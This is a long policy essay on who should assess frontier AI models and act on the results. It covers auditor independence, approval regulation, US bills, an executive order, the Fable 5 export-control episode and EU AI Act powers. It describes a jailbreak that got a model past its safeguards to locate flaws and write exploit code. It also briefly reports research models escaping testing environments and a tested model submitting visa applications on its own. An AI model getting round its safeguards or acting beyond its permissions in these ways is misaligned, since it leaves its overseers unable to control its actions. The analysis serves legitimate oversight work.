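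Candour is worth protecting only if it leads to action. If the engineer tells the assessor about the filter and the company releases the model unchanged, the public is not much better off. One compromise would be to let staff discuss weaknesses freely during testing, but require the developer to respond in writing to any serious problem that remained at the end. The assessor would still have no veto, but the developer would find it harder to ignore the problem.

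Liability is another reason. Brundage and colleagues point out that auditors are usually much smaller than the companies they examine. A company might sue over a report that hurt its share price, and an auditor who feared this might turn down the riskiest systems, where its work would be most useful. Brundage and colleagues recommend legal protection for auditors who work in good faith, provided that it does not leave a harm for which nobody is liable. Giving assessors a veto would add to this risk, because developers could blame them for lost sales and victims could blame them for approving a model that caused a disaster.

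Giving assessors authority also raises a question of legitimacy. An expert in breaking filters can tell the public how easily a filter breaks, but she has no special standing to decide how much danger of an outbreak the public should accept in return for faster laboratory work. Kalkar and colleagues would not let assessors determine which risks warrant government intervention. They also worry that assessors and developers' staff move in the same professional and social circles and think about AI risk in similar ways. Moving the decision from developers to assessors might change the incentives but leave many of the assumptions in place.

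This objection would be much weaker if a legislature or regulator set the standard and the assessor only judged whether the model met it. A garage that fails a car for bad brakes is applying a safety standard that others chose. But Brundage and colleagues report that generally accepted and sufficiently detailed criteria for auditing frontier AI do not yet exist. Until they do, an assessor with a veto would have to set the standard as well as apply it.

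The case for giving independent assessors authority is strongest for questions of fact. Assessors should be able to choose their own tests, publish unwelcome conclusions and say whether a fix worked, all without the developer's permission. The case is weaker for letting them decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. They could still recommend a halt, as the independent boards that monitor medical trials do, and leave the final decision to someone else.

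### Who pays the assessor

Even this more limited authority is valuable only if the assessor is willing to deliver bad news. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* maps every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards, the documents in which developers describe a new model and its testing. Developers ran 68% of the 519 evaluations themselves. The same few outside organisations appeared in several developers' system cards, and some had received funding from developers they helped to evaluate. Funding for the outside evaluations came mostly from a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources, and was more concentrated than chance would explain.

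The map covers only the relationships that funders and assessors have disclosed. Counting evaluations also gives a quick set of questions the same weight as a long study, so the count cannot show how much influence outsiders had on any release. Still, an assessor worried about losing a client or donor would have few others to replace them.

Assessors have tried to address this with their own rules. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, calls for assessors to keep full editorial control over their work. Under its conditions, frontier companies should not own or govern the assessors or give them other significant business, and no payment should depend on what the assessors find. The forum has also published AEF-1, a longer standard for outside evaluations in general.

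*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that this standard has many gaps. For example, one item on the standard's checklist is whether any evaluation staff also work for the developer or a direct competitor. The answer for METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic was "No", even though one evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job during the assessment. By comparison, the scientific journal *PNAS* treats competing interests as relevant if they arose in the 48 months before an author submitted a paper.

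An assessor's ties to a developer's rival can matter too. OpenAI announced Goodfire as one of its embedded assessors in November 2026, and Anthropic had invested in Goodfire the year before. If Anthropic still holds that stake, the standard would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not bar Goodfire from assessing OpenAI. Bak-Coleman does not show that either relationship changed a finding, but conflict-of-interest rules exist because outsiders usually cannot tell whether one did.

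An assessor's hope of repeat work is a harder problem. Even with no shares, no job offer and a fixed fee, an assessor could know that it might not be invited back after a harsh report. Brundage and colleagues agree that, for this reason, a ban on paying for favourable results is not enough, and they wanted progress on other payment models by the end of 2026. Kalkar and colleagues give a precedent from before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid agencies to rate the securities that the banks were selling. A bank that did not get the top rating from one agency could go to another, and many risky securities ended up with top ratings.

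### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on how to fix this comes from pollution audits of factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required many of its more polluting plants to hire a private auditor each year to measure their emissions and report to the state pollution regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement over two years (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). They randomly split 473 plants into two roughly equal groups and left one group under the old rules.

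In the other group, plants no longer chose or paid their auditors. The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, and a central fund paid each auditor a flat fee. Independent engineers did back-checks, repeating the auditors' measurements at a sample of plants. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

The old system produced largely false results. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, while back-checks put the figure at 59%. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading complied. The plants also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on a combined measure of air and water pollutants, and the worst polluters made the largest cuts. The improvement was modest, but it came from changing the auditors'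 incentives, without changing the pollution limits.

The experiment is good evidence that companies should not choose or pay their own assessors. But the researchers changed several things at once, so it doesn't show exactly how much each change contributed. This matters for AI because some parts of the reform would be much easier to copy than others.

Central payment is probably the easiest. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that frontier companies pay into a common assessment fund, since philanthropy is too unpredictable to support the work. The Federation of American Scientists proposes a federal clearinghouse that would collect the fees and mediate the assignment of auditors, but companies could choose whether to join. A voluntary scheme may be easier to start, but the developers with the most to hide would have the most reason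 to stay out. The compulsory fund that Kalkar and colleagues propose avoids this problem but needs legislation.

Random assignment would be harder for AI than it was in Gujarat, where many auditors could take the same readings from a chimney. Very few organisations can test whether a model would help someone grow a dangerous microbe. A lottery among two or three candidates would offer little protection, particularly if they all depended on the same donors. Kalkar and colleagues suggest rotation or competitive selection among qualified assessors, which would at least stop the developer from choosing its own assessor.

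Back-checks might work better for AI than for factories in one respect. A second team can run the same test on the same version of a model, if the developer has kept that version and grants access, whereas a factory's emissions change from day to day. Repeating the test would catch an assessor who had misreported a score, but it would do less about one who had chosen an easy test, so someone would also have to review the choice of test. Two honest assessors can also disagree about whether the same AI test result is dangerous, whereas in Gujarat the law set a numerical limit for each pollutant. Kalkar and colleagues propose that the designation body inspect a mixture of random and high-stakes evaluations, and make assessors pay for further testing if their conclusions lack support.

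The auditors in Gujarat had no veto themselves, but they sent their readings to a regulator that could punish a plant or even close it. The regulator's power is probably a large part of why the plants cut their pollution once the auditors reported more honestly. Most AI assessors don't report to a body with similar power.

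## The case for a regulator that can stop a release

Many people want an AI regulator that could stop a company from releasing a model, with powers like those of the regulator in Gujarat. Their main argument is that a release could hurt people who never agreed to the risk. Someone who has never used an AI model could still die in an outbreak that a model helped to start, and she cannot avoid that risk by switching to another product. She has no say in who runs the company or which assessors examine it, but she can vote, which gives her at least some influence over a public body.

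The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) applies this argument to Britain. The committee, a cross-party group of MPs, wants the government, which answers to Parliament, to decide which risks society should accept. Another reason it gives is that the AI Security Institute relies on developers' cooperation, so the institute cannot be sure of seeing a new model before release, and no one has to act if it considers the model more dangerous than the company does. In the United States, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and a coalition that included Consumer Reports and Common Cause asked Senate leaders for safety standards that the government would set and enforce.

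Accepting a risk is partly a judgement about values, as it was in the biology case, so the argument does not depend on officials understanding AI better than developers do. Voting is a weak form of influence, though. Few people will choose a candidate because of how an agency handled one model, and an outbreak that began with an American model could kill people who can't vote in the United States. Courts and legislators are a firmer check on a regulator.

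### How approval regulation works

*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) describes approval regulation as combining compulsory testing with a veto. Governments can also require tests without a veto, for instance by making companies report their results.

The best-known example is the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell new medicines. A company has to register a new drug with the FDA before trying it on people. The company then tests for basic toxicity, and later for safety and effectiveness in patients, while the FDA follows the results roughly as they come in. The company then submits a huge dossier of trial results and manufacturing data, which the FDA uses to decide whether to approve the drug. After approval, the FDA can still demand further trials, change the label or take the drug off the market.

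For an AI model, the process might work like this:

1. The developer registers the model before the main tests begin, which makes it harder to hide a test that goes badly.
2. The regulator specifies the tests it needs, such as the volunteer study in the biology case and an attempt to get past the filter.
3. The developer or an independent assessor runs the tests, and the regulator sees the results as they come in.
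4. The developer submits the results and argues that the residual risk is acceptable.
5. The regulator approves the release, refuses it, asks for more evidence, or sets conditions, such as limiting some biology features to verified laboratories.
6. The regulator monitors the model after release and can reopen the decision. Before connecting the model to software that designs experiments, the developer would have to apply again.

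The veto also affects how companies test. Carpenter and Ezell explain that a regulator probably wants more evidence than a company would collect on its own, so the company does more tests and follows the regulator's methods more closely. Drug companies make most of their profit from new products, so even a successful company wants to stay on good terms with the regulator that will judge its next drug. AI developers release new models every few months, so they would have a similar incentive.

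But Carpenter and Ezell do not claim that this system is the best one even for medicines, and they think a simple copy would suit frontier AI badly. A drug is a specific molecule, and researchers know a lot about the harms drugs tend to cause, such as liver damage. An AI product is much harder to define when its developer keeps updating the model and other companies build on it, and nobody has a reliable list of the harms to look for.

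### The burden of proof

When the evidence is inconclusive, the decision to release a model can depend on who has the burden of proof. Suppose the people with the model in the volunteer study had written only slightly better plans, and the difference could have been due to chance. The release would go ahead if a regulator had to prove that the model was dangerous, but it would wait for a larger study if the developer had to show that the risk was acceptable.

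Today's evaluations leave this burden with the public. Some critics conclude that evaluations are of little use until a law requires companies to act on them, and that evaluations distract people from passing such a law. The second claim is doubtful, because a legislature that wants evidence of safety needs tests to ask for and people who can interpret the results.

If the developer bears the burden of proof, the law also has to say how much the developer must show. Nobody can prove that a general-purpose model will never contribute to a disaster, so a law that demanded such proof would amount to a ban. A narrower rule might require the developer to show that skilled testers, given a month and good access, could not get certain kinds of help from the model. The FDA also began without a finished standard, and its requirements developed alongside pharmacology and trial methods.

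### The proposals

American politicians have proposed both advance approval and emergency powers. A 2025 bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would have barred companies from selling an advanced AI system across state lines until it met safety criteria under an Energy Department programme (Nextgov, *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market*, 2025). A July 2026 bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies (Roll Call, *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). A Senate draft reported in September 2026 would have combined a power to block models with a ban on state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

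By early December, there were three serious bills on frontier AI, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and give the government some power to block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act comes closest to approval regulation because it would require developers to get a licence before releasing an advanced model. Schiff announced the bill on 3 December in a press release carried by Targeted News Service. Testing would be done by independent verification organisations, the licensed private assessors that Kalkar and colleagues also propose. In September, Schiff had also called for a law requiring independent monitors inside AI companies (*With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, 2026).

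The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies to test models before internal or public use. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The bill would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body, limit how fast a developer's models gain new capabilities. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Rep. Sara Jacobs's office, describes a separate emergency power for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". Hashim and colleagues consider the Act the strongest of the three bills, but most of its measures would take 18 months to come into effect.

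Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would let releases go ahead unless the government intervened. Her office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes the July version, which she has since revised. The largest developers would hire a verification organisation to assess them continuously. If the organisation decided that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary. A catastrophic risk means a material risk that the model will contribute to a single incident with at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage.

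The Secretary could then restrict the model for up to 45 days on a preliminary judgement, usually after giving the developer a chance to fix the problem. A final order would need a written finding and would last 90 days, and each renewal would need a new finding. Every order would have to state what the developer must do to get it lifted. The developer could ask for a fast hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order. After that, the developer could go to court.

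Mike Sexton of the think tank Third Way criticises the bill for never requiring anyone to decide, before a model is released, whether to block it. Sexton's *Check Before Launch* (2026) proposes a compulsory review by either CAISI or licensed private verifiers, with models that fail kept off the market. Sexton writes that the goal is not to give the government a standing veto, but if the government did the review, its power to fail a model seems to amount to one.

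Two proposals come from the industry. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies, and a government power to block risky training. A developer would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) calls for compulsory government testing of the most advanced models before release. It would have legislatures grant a series of powers in advance, from demanding information up to limiting a company's access to computing power if necessary.

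In the table, a dash marks a detail that the summaries of these proposals do not settle.

| Proposal | Trigger | Who tests | Who decides | If the regulator is silent | Time limit | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Release of an advanced model | Licensed private verifiers | Commerce Department | No release | — | — |
| SAFE AI Act | Internal or public use of a frontier model | Government evaluators inside the company | Commerce Secretary | — | — | Sponsors promise "due process" |
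| FRONTIER Act (July version) | Imminent catastrophic risk | Private verifier hired by the developer | Commerce Secretary | Release goes ahead | Orders last 45 or 90 days | Hearing, then federal courts |
| Amodei's plan | Risky training; use of a much stronger model to build the next | Outside testers and evaluators inside companies | Government, for risky training | — | Wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before building the next model | — |
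| Microsoft | Release of a model at the frontier | Government, as well as the company and third parties | Government | No release until the government has tested | — | — |
| Sexton | Public release of a frontier model | CAISI or licensed private verifiers | CAISI or the verifiers | No release without a review | Decisions must be time-bound; no review deadline | Decisions reversible where possible; no appeal process described |
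| Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee | A power to restrict or halt deployment | Independent verifiers | Government, accountable to Parliament | — | — | — |

The MONITOR Act and Sexton's plan put the burden of proof most clearly on the developer. The July version of the FRONTIER Act leaves it with the government, even at the hearing after an emergency order. The Commons committee combines the two approaches. It wants developers to produce safety evidence before release, and it wants a power to halt deployment.

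### Expertise and delay

A regulator needs staff who can tell a good safety argument from a bad one. Sexton considers CAISI's $15 million budget too small for systematic assessment and wants Congress to raise it to at least $100 million a year. More money would help CAISI hire people, but improving the science would take longer. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, says nobody can yet say how much testing is enough to call a system safe. It favours licensing private verifiers to draw talent and investment into the field.

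A developer that doesn't know when it has tested enough also doesn't know whether its model is safe to release. Any other decision-maker would have the same problem, so the weak science of evaluations is a poor reason to leave the decision with the developer. As with a short audit, though, the regulator would learn much more from a failed test than from a passed one.

Delay is a more serious objection. The FDA can take years to act, which is far longer than the usual gap between one AI model and the next. A six-month review could keep a model off the market until its developer had built several better ones. It could also deprive hospitals and software defenders of useful help. Hiring more officials would shorten the queue, but Carpenter and Ezell point out that the main cost of approval regulation comes from the required experiments, not the decision itself. If the regulator required a year-long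 study of how novices perform in a laboratory, more staff would not shorten it.

Much depends on whether a developer may release a model when the regulator has not reached a decision. Requiring explicit approval means an understaffed regulator will block harmless models by accident, while allowing release by default may let through the hardest cases, because they take longest to examine. One compromise would be a deadline that the regulator could extend once, with written reasons. During the review, the developer could offer the model to a limited group, since Sexton already wants trusted defenders of critical infrastructure to get access first.

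### Political use

A government could also use its power over releases to punish a company it dislikes. In June 2026, the US government effectively suspended access to Anthropic's Fable 5 after another company reported a way around its safeguards. Sexton questions whether a developer on better terms with the White House would have been treated the same way. Under a licensing system, officials would have an opportunity to punish a company each time it sought approval for a new model.

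Sexton replies that the White House can already block models in practice, so a law with clear criteria would make its behaviour more predictable. This is a good reply if the law replaces the White House's improvised powers instead of adding to them. The July version of the FRONTIER Act is meant to replace them by making the Commerce Secretary's orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Congress would also receive a copy of each order.

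Licensing needs protection against misuse even more than an emergency power does. An official has to issue an order to misuse an emergency power, and a court can examine that order, but under a licensing law the official may be able to hurt a developer just by leaving its application unanswered. Developers therefore need a deadline for licensing decisions and a court that can enforce it.

Private verifiers could keep some decisions away from politicians, but under the FRONTIER Act the Commerce Secretary would still decide whether to issue an order. Sexton shares the worry about verifiers paid by the companies they examine, and adds that private verifiers would find it harder than a government agency to use classified information.

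### Regulatory capture

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Capture happens when a regulator comes to serve the companies it is supposed to control. People also use the term for rules that large companies support because smaller rivals cannot afford to comply.

AI companies have asked for regulation before. OpenAI advocated licensing powerful models in 2023, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. Microsoft now wants governments to build on emerging industry standards while keeping authority over the requirements. That would save time, but it would also give the companies that wrote those standards early influence over the tests.

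A law can spare smaller companies much of the cost. Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, a developer would need a private verifier only if it had revenue above $5 billion and had spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years. These thresholds would protect start-ups, but they could also exempt a small company that found a cheap way to build a dangerous model. Amodei's proposed wait would probably affect the leading developers most, because they have much stronger models to build on. Consumer groups with no model to sell also want binding rules, as the coalition's letter shows. A company's support for a rule is a reason to examine the details, but it doesn't show that the rule is bad.

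Some of the danger would remain even under a well-written law. If a good reputation with the regulator leads to faster approval, established companies have an advantage over newcomers. Carpenter and Ezell also suspect that approval regulation works best in an industry with few companies, because the regulator can keep track of them. Critics fear that approval regulation would create that kind of industry.

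### Open weights and internal use

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wants stronger safeguards for irreversible releases because nobody can recall published weights. But a veto comes too late once a model's weights are public, and a national regulator has little power over foreign developers. The committee notes that companies in the United States and China build most of the leading models, and that Chinese developers increasingly publish their weights. A British regulator could order a British company to stop offering such a model, but it could not stop people from running copies on their own machines.

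Blocking the next release could still be worthwhile. If a model is well ahead of the public ones, keeping its weights private gives other people time to prepare. Microsoft wants governments and companies to use the time between a breakthrough and its wider spread to fix vulnerable software and strengthen screening of biological orders. It also proposes identity checks on customers who buy enough computing power to train a frontier model, which would help a regulator find developers that had not applied for approval.

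Models can also cause harm before anyone applies to release them, as they did when research models escaped their testing environments. A veto over public release would not have prevented that harm. Drug regulation deals with a similar problem by requiring permission before the first human trial, and several of the AI proposals also apply before release. The SAFE AI Act covers internal use, the July version of the FRONTIER Act lets the Secretary restrict development as well, and Amodei's plan includes power over training.

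The regulator can use these powers only on models it knows about. A large drug trial is hard to hide because hospitals, funding agencies and outside scientists usually know about it, but an AI developer can run a new model on its own servers without telling anyone. The evaluators that the SAFE AI Act would place inside companies could help, but only if they had enough access to find models the company had not mentioned.

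## How governments have used their powers so far

Most of the powers in those bills don't exist yet, but governments already have some ways to act on a bad evaluation result. In June 2026, the US government used one of them to take two leading models off the market for 18 days. In August, the European Commission gained the power to fine developers that break the EU's rules on general-purpose models. California's frontier AI law took effect in January, and Illinois has enacted one that will require audits. This record is short, but it is the most direct evidence of whether governments make these decisions well.

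It helps to judge the process behind a government's decision as well as the result, because a bad process can still produce the right answer, and with so few cases it would be hard to tell skill from luck. A developer needs to know the criteria in advance so it can tell what to fix. It also needs the government's reasons so it can respond to them, and a court or other body to appeal to if the government won't listen. The people who test models need to be separate from the politicians who decide what to do, because a politician who wants a certain decision may otherwise press the testers for a finding that supports it.

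### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), which told federal agencies to set up a system for testing powerful models before release. The tests cover only hacking ability, so a model that helped beginners grow a dangerous microbe could stay outside the system if it was poor at hacking.

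The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects sensitive government networks, has the central role. It helps build a classified benchmark, a secret set of tests with a secret threshold. After consulting other officials, its director decides whether a model has reached the threshold and counts as a "covered frontier model". A developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before offering it to other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

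The order does not specify what happens after a bad evaluation result. Participation is voluntary, and under one clause the order cannbe read as authorizing compulsory licensing. On paper, a developer could learn that its model was alarmingly good at hacking and release it anyway. Another clause prevents anyone from using the order to claim rights against the government in court, so a developer that disputed a finding could not rely on the order to challenge it.

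A dangerous model could go undetected if a major developer declines to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or the review is too short to find the problem, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director has authority both to set the standard and to decide whether a model meets it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. The federation suggests having research centres that work mainly for the government, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, do the assessments and leaving the final decision with federal agencies. These centres don't depend on developers for money, so they would have no stake in the result.

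Keeping the test questions secret makes sense, because a developer that had seen them could train its model to do badly on them and so escape designation. That reason doesn't apply to the criteria for choosing trusted partners, which the government has not published either.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The government made its first major decision about a released model ten days after the order, and did not rely on the order to make it. Anthropic had released Fable 5 for general use on 9 June. At the same time, it had released Claude Mythos 5, a version of the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to only a small number of Project Glasswing partners for defensive work.

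Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a technique for getting past a model's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the findings to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, according to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026). Bessent did not directly oversee AI testing, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote to Anthropic within about a day.

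Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June. It imposed export controls, which restrict the supply of technology to foreigners. Anthropic needed a licence to provide either model to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no details of the security concern, and officials had offered only verbal evidence.

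Most of what is publicly known about that evidence comes from Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable to identify several software flaws, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. When Anthropic then tested other models on the same material, several less capable ones found the same flaws, and every model tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. If this is right, the jailbreak gave attackers almost no new capability.

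Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the finding down, and Rasser noted in July that it remained unclear whether any third party had validated Amazon's claims. There is even less evidence for the government's side. A senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the problem, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls*. That would mean the government was reacting partly to the company's behaviour, and rerunning the tests couldn't show whether that behaviour was reckless. Fortune (2026) reported that a cybersecurity chief executive who had seen the findings thought the research wasn't geared towards attack. But a defender's research can still help an attacker, so this doesn't settle how dangerous the technique was.

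To get the controls lifted, Anthropic worked with the government on a new classifier, an automated filter that detects a particular kind of request. The company reported that the filter blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, but also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Anthropic also reported that CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong.

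On 26 June the government let some American organisations, reportedly about 100, use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned to the public the next day. Lutnick said the government lifted the controls because Anthropic had agreed to detect and address security risks proactively, according to a Financial Times report cited in Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). Anthropic had also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models, prompt warning of serious jailbreaks, and computing power for government tests.

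The process did badly on all four tests. Neither the industry nor the government had an agreed standard for how serious a jailbreak must be before anyone acts. The letter didn't explain the concern. The warning came to a member of the Cabinet from one company's chief executive, not from a separate testing body. Amazon's interests were mixed, since it builds its own models and is also a large investor in Anthropic, but the government needed some independent check on the claim either way.

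An appeal was possible in principle. An Anthropic customer, Legion LegalTech, sued on 23 June, and the government lifted the controls a week later. The government relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, but it is unsettled whether a foreigner sending a question to a model on an American server counts as an export, because the software never leaves the country.

The mitigation was also poorly chosen. The restriction depended on nationality because export law does, but if foreign criminals could get past Fable's safeguards, American ones could do so just as easily. The restriction also covered Mythos 5, although the reported jailbreak concerned Fable's safeguards. Organisations that were using Mythos 5 for defence therefore lost it. A narrower order might have given Anthropic a week to block the technique.

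In the government's defence, it acted within about a day of the warning, when it may have been hard to know how far the jailbreak went. The developer then fixed the reported weakness in under three weeks. Waiting for a full technical review could have left a dangerous gap open. But the need for speed excuses starting with a blunt restriction more than it excuses keeping it in place for 18 days without publishing the evidence.

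Secrecy also made it harder to dismiss the possibility that the June order was retaliation against Anthropic. In March the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply chain risk after it sought limits on the use of its models, and a senior Pentagon official had publicly called its chief executive a liar. Rasser does not claim that the order was retaliation, and argues that even a sound technical case needed a proper process.

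Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google have started drafting a common scale for jailbreaks. It would score how much a technique adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it works for, how little effort an attacker needs, and how easily other people could find it. By Anthropic's description, the June technique would score low on the first two. It might score high on the others, since it essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. With such a scale, each side would have had to identify which part of the finding it was relying on, though this wouldn't have settled the dispute.

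### Voluntary testing or de facto licensing?

Two weeks after the order to Anthropic, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners instead of the public. OpenAI wrote that the government had requested this, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "bad news". On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

In early August the administration finalised the voluntary testing framework that Executive Order 14409 called for, but did not publish it. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology (Fortune, 2026). The framework was still unpublished on 10 September (CBS News, 2026). A month later, Conner (2026) pointed out in the Lawfare article *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders still didn't know which models the framework covered, who could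 read it, or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

In the Center for American Progress article *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), Conner argues that the administration now sets the standard for frontier models, decides when companies may release them and influences who gets them early, without explicit authority from Congress. No law requires developers to take part, but they have all seen what happened to Anthropic, so even a polite request to delay a release carries an implied threat.

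Conner's employer is on the American left, but a writer at the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, made much the same argument. In *What Should Be Done* (2026), the writer recalls predicting, when Trump signed the order, that the voluntary programme would become compulsory preapproval.

The evidence for this is one order and one request, both within a few weeks, and OpenAI might have agreed to a limited launch even without the example of Anthropic. "Licensing" also overstates the legal position, since the executive order did not require OpenAI to wait for permission. But the word seems a fair description of the choice a developer faces, because a company that releases a model against the government's wishes now has to consider that it could lose the product overnight. In one respect the company is worse off than under a real licensing law, which would give it criteria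 to meet and a formal refusal it could challenge.

Conner accepts that a government may need to restrict a dangerous model, and that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but worries about a president who holds this power alone and in secret. Such a president could name one party's national committee a trusted partner before an election and leave out the other, or hold back one company's model while approving one from a rival in which the president's family had invested. These abuses are hypothetical, but if the rules are unpublished, outsiders would have trouble finding out whether anything like them had happened.

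### The federal testing centre

To decide well, a government needs its own findings, and CAISI exists to provide them. It is small but has some of the strongest technical staff in Washington, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Transformer adds that nobody in the federal government or at the AI companies has a legal duty to listen to CAISI, and that its evaluations seem to have had little influence. Executive Order 14409 gives the leading roles in model testing to the Treasury, the NSA and Homeland Security, which need only consult the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI.

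An Associated Press investigation of 8 November, carried by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), found that the centre had no permanent leader. A new director lost the job in April within days of starting, and the replacement resigned after a few months. The centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The AP puts its funding at $10 million a year, which is lower than Sexton's figure and about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets.

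Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the AP that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not respond to specific questions about the centre. Nothing in the officials' account shows that anyone has altered a finding, and some people think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money.

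Because the centre has stopped publishing its results, the public could not easily tell if the arrangement went wrong and the centre deferred to the government instead of testing honestly. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* describes a Wall Street Journal report that officials told the centre to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government implemented the executive order. If the centre still published them, readers could compare its findings with the government's decision and ask about any gap.

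### A deadline for hiring auditors

Meanwhile, the administration has asked companies to regulate themselves. In September, Trump signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Microsoft and Amazon did not sign.

A new federal task force, the Super Intelligence Force, deals with the companies. Its first action followed an incident in which a model that Anthropic was testing submitted visa applications, according to a State Department spokesman (Gold, 2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*). The task force told developers to report incidents and warned that it would not tolerate "a failure to take responsibility" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

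In December the task force and the companies agreed that by 31 December each company would hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each company should have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges remain voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish their work.

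A company can meet the first deadline by signing a contract. Each developer will hire its own auditor, the arrangement that produced so many false readings in Gujarat. The published commitments do not require developers to fix what an auditor finds. The deadlines are still an improvement on the September accord, which had none. In January, people will be able to ask each of the six companies who its auditor is.

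### The European Union

European law is much more explicit about what happens after a bad result. The EU's AI Act of 2024 covers general-purpose models, with extra duties for the developers of those that pose "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones. The European Commission, the EU's executive, supervises them through its AI Office. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce three main powers:

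- Under Article 91, it can demand documents and other information from a developer. It has to state the legal basis and purpose of the demand.
- Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself, either because the documents are not enough to judge compliance or to investigate a systemic risk. It can require access to the model, including source code, and the Commission can appoint independent experts to do the work.
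- Under Article 93, the Commission can request measures. These include changes to comply with certain duties, mitigations for a systemic risk, and restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model.

A developer that refuses a requested measure can face a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Before requesting a measure, the AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with the developer. If the developer offers suitable mitigations during the dialogue, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter.

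Under Article 93, the Commission can request a mitigation for a systemic risk only if an evaluation under Article 92 has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". Oddly, the provision on withdrawing a model, a more drastic step, doesn't repeat that condition and relies on the general requirement that a measure be necessary and appropriate. A court would probably still expect strong evidence for a withdrawal.

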